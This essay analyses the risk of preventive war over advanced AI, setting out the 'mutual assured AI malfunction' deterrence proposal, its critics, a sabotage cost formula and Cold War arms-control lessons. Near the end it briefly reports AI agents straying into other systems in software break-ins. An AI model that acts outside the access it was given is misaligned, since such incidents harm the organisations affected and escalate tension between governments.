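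An article from the Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon research centre, says the United States, Russia and China are adding AI to their nuclear systems "at speed". The public evidence is thin, however, and does not rule out that they are moving slowly. If they are, they have more time to agree on a common rule before each builds a different system.

### The race for advanced AI

A longer-term fear is AI that could outperform people at nearly every task. If a government believes that the first country to build such a system will dominate the others, it has a motive to stop its rival from finishing. Attacking for this reason would be prevention rather than pre-emption, because the attacker fears that the enemy will be too strong later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider two motives for war: to secure the advantages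 of advanced AI for oneself, or to deny them to a rival.

The belief has powerful supporters. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended that the United States launch a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build general AI. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Beijing might start if it believed what American officials say.

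Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this fear could keep the peace. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, for instance by making the ocean "transparent" and exposing their submarines.
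2. Its rivals could not accept this, and would act before it succeeded.
3. They could do so fairly easily, because large AI projects depend on data centres, power supplies and software that an enemy can damage. They could begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres.
4. Each government, knowing that its rivals would do this, would not try for sole control in the first place.

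Hendrycks and colleagues compare the outcome to the 1972 treaty on missile defences, in which both superpowers accepted that they would remain vulnerable to each other.

Critics point out that under mutual assured destruction a government retaliates after an attack nobody could miss, whereas under MAIM it has to act beforehand, on a guess about how far a rival's research has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this its main objection. The guess would be hard to get right because a decisive advance might be a better training method that no satellite could see.

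The cost of sabotage matters as well. Let q be the chance that the rival is about to gain sole control, L the loss if it does, and K the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. Sabotage is then worth it when:

q × L > K

If L is 100 and a covert cyberattack would do the attacker 5 units of harm, a government would sabotage its rival if it thought the chance of danger was above 5 per cent. A rumour might be enough, so such sabotage would be common. If bombing a data centre would do the attacker 60 units of harm, the government would wait until it was more than 60 per cent sure of the danger, and by then the rival might have finished.

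In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. AI companies will keep improving their security whatever it does to deterrence, because it protects them from thieves and terrorists.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on an internet forum, objects that a race to superintelligence offers different rewards from a nuclear standoff. Nobody wins a nuclear war between states that can both retaliate, so each does best by leaving the other alone. But a race to superintelligence seems to offer the winner an enormous prize, which tempts each country to rush for it in secret and its rivals to attack early.

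RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the proposal and calls its threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of the proposal published by AI Frontiers, replies that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. It adds that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would once have sounded absurd too. This may be right about the ethics, but it does not help a government that cannot tell whether its rival is seeking dominance or improving a commercial product such as a coding assistant.

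MAIM would also undermine the safeguards that Washington and Beijing are discussing. An incident channel depends on governments believing that some intrusions are accidents. If both sides openly treated sabotage of AI projects as legitimate, an American AI agent that strayed into a Chinese AI laboratory would look like the start of deliberate sabotage, and few people in Beijing would believe it was an accident.

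Other proposals try to weaken the motive instead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead to crush them. This lowers L in the formula, perhaps enough to keep a frightened government from attacking. But a country planning to crush its rivals would give the same assurance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that Washington make its AI industry and defences tough enough to withstand whatever a rival's AI could do. This approach does not require either side to trust the other, although a rival might see the stronger defences as preparation for a race.

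*Demonstrating Restraint* notes that specialists disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. Leaders would have to believe that a rival could gain a sudden and permanent lead, and accept war with a nuclear power now to prevent it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949, and the Truman administration studied a preventive war against the Soviet Union but rejected it.

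### Do rivals learn to live with a new weapon?

The risk may also fall over time as engineers find and fix faults, officers learn what their systems cannot do, and governments get used to each other's habits. If the yearly risk fell by 5 per cent every year, as in the last row of the first table, the total risk would stay below 10 per cent however long the rivalry lasted. The Cold War is the main test of this view.

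| Year | Event | Years after the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first nuclear weapon | 0 |
| 1961 | Berlin crisis | 12 |
| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | 13 |
| 1963 | Hotline; ban on most nuclear tests | 14 |
| 1968 | Treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opens for signature | 19 |
| 1972 | First limits on long-range missiles and missile defences | 23 |
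| 1987 | Treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles | 38 |

An optimist can say that the American and Soviet governments learned. They never had another crisis as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, and they repeatedly reached agreements while remaining enemies. They also learned without treaties. American engineers redesigned warheads so that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at a single point would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a significant nuclear blast. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no treaty among the great powers forbids it.

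However, the United States and the Soviet Union took 14 years to set up a direct line between their leaders, and the worst crises came before that. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and one in two. He was guessing, and not every such war would have gone nuclear. Even so, a single one-in-three risk is as large as the total risk over 81 years at 0.5 per cent a year. If governments need a crisis like that to learn how to reduce the risk, they face most of the danger before they learn.

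Some lessons did not last. Supporters of arms control adopted Schelling's idea that each superpower is safer when both can retaliate, but according to the National Academies, the two countries' armed forces have kept trying to threaten each other's nuclear weapons. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 came long after the leaders had learned caution. With New START gone, the two countries have also given up much of what they had built together.

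AI may be harder to learn about than nuclear weapons were. New warheads differed from old ones in size and accuracy, but, as Sullivan wrote in Mint, "you basically knew what you were dealing with". An officer who learns the weaknesses of one AI model may be working with a different one a year later. RAND (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life as companies and governments rely more on autonomous agents. Frequent incidents would give people more to learn from, but also more chances to make a fatal mistake.

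Countries also learn more slowly when each learns alone. If an American warning centre discovers that its software mistakes a certain kind of cloud for a missile, Chinese officers will not benefit unless somebody tells them. This is a reason to exchange testing methods early, and it weakens the claim that time can substitute for an agreement. During the Cold War, much of the learning came from the two sides sharing information.

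The record on AI contains some encouraging signs. Washington and Beijing agreed to the human-control pledge and the incident channel without first coming close to war. Companies learned about stray agents from that summer's software break-ins, which did very little harm. Kang reported that in Shenzhen, Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three largest nuclear powers to communicate in a crisis. By this measure, the rivals are ahead of where Washington and Moscow were in the 1950s. But they have been slower to carry out what they agreed. The 1963 hotline was working about ten weeks after Washington and Moscow signed the agreement for it, while ten weeks after the September summit, no one had announced the opening of the AI incident channel.
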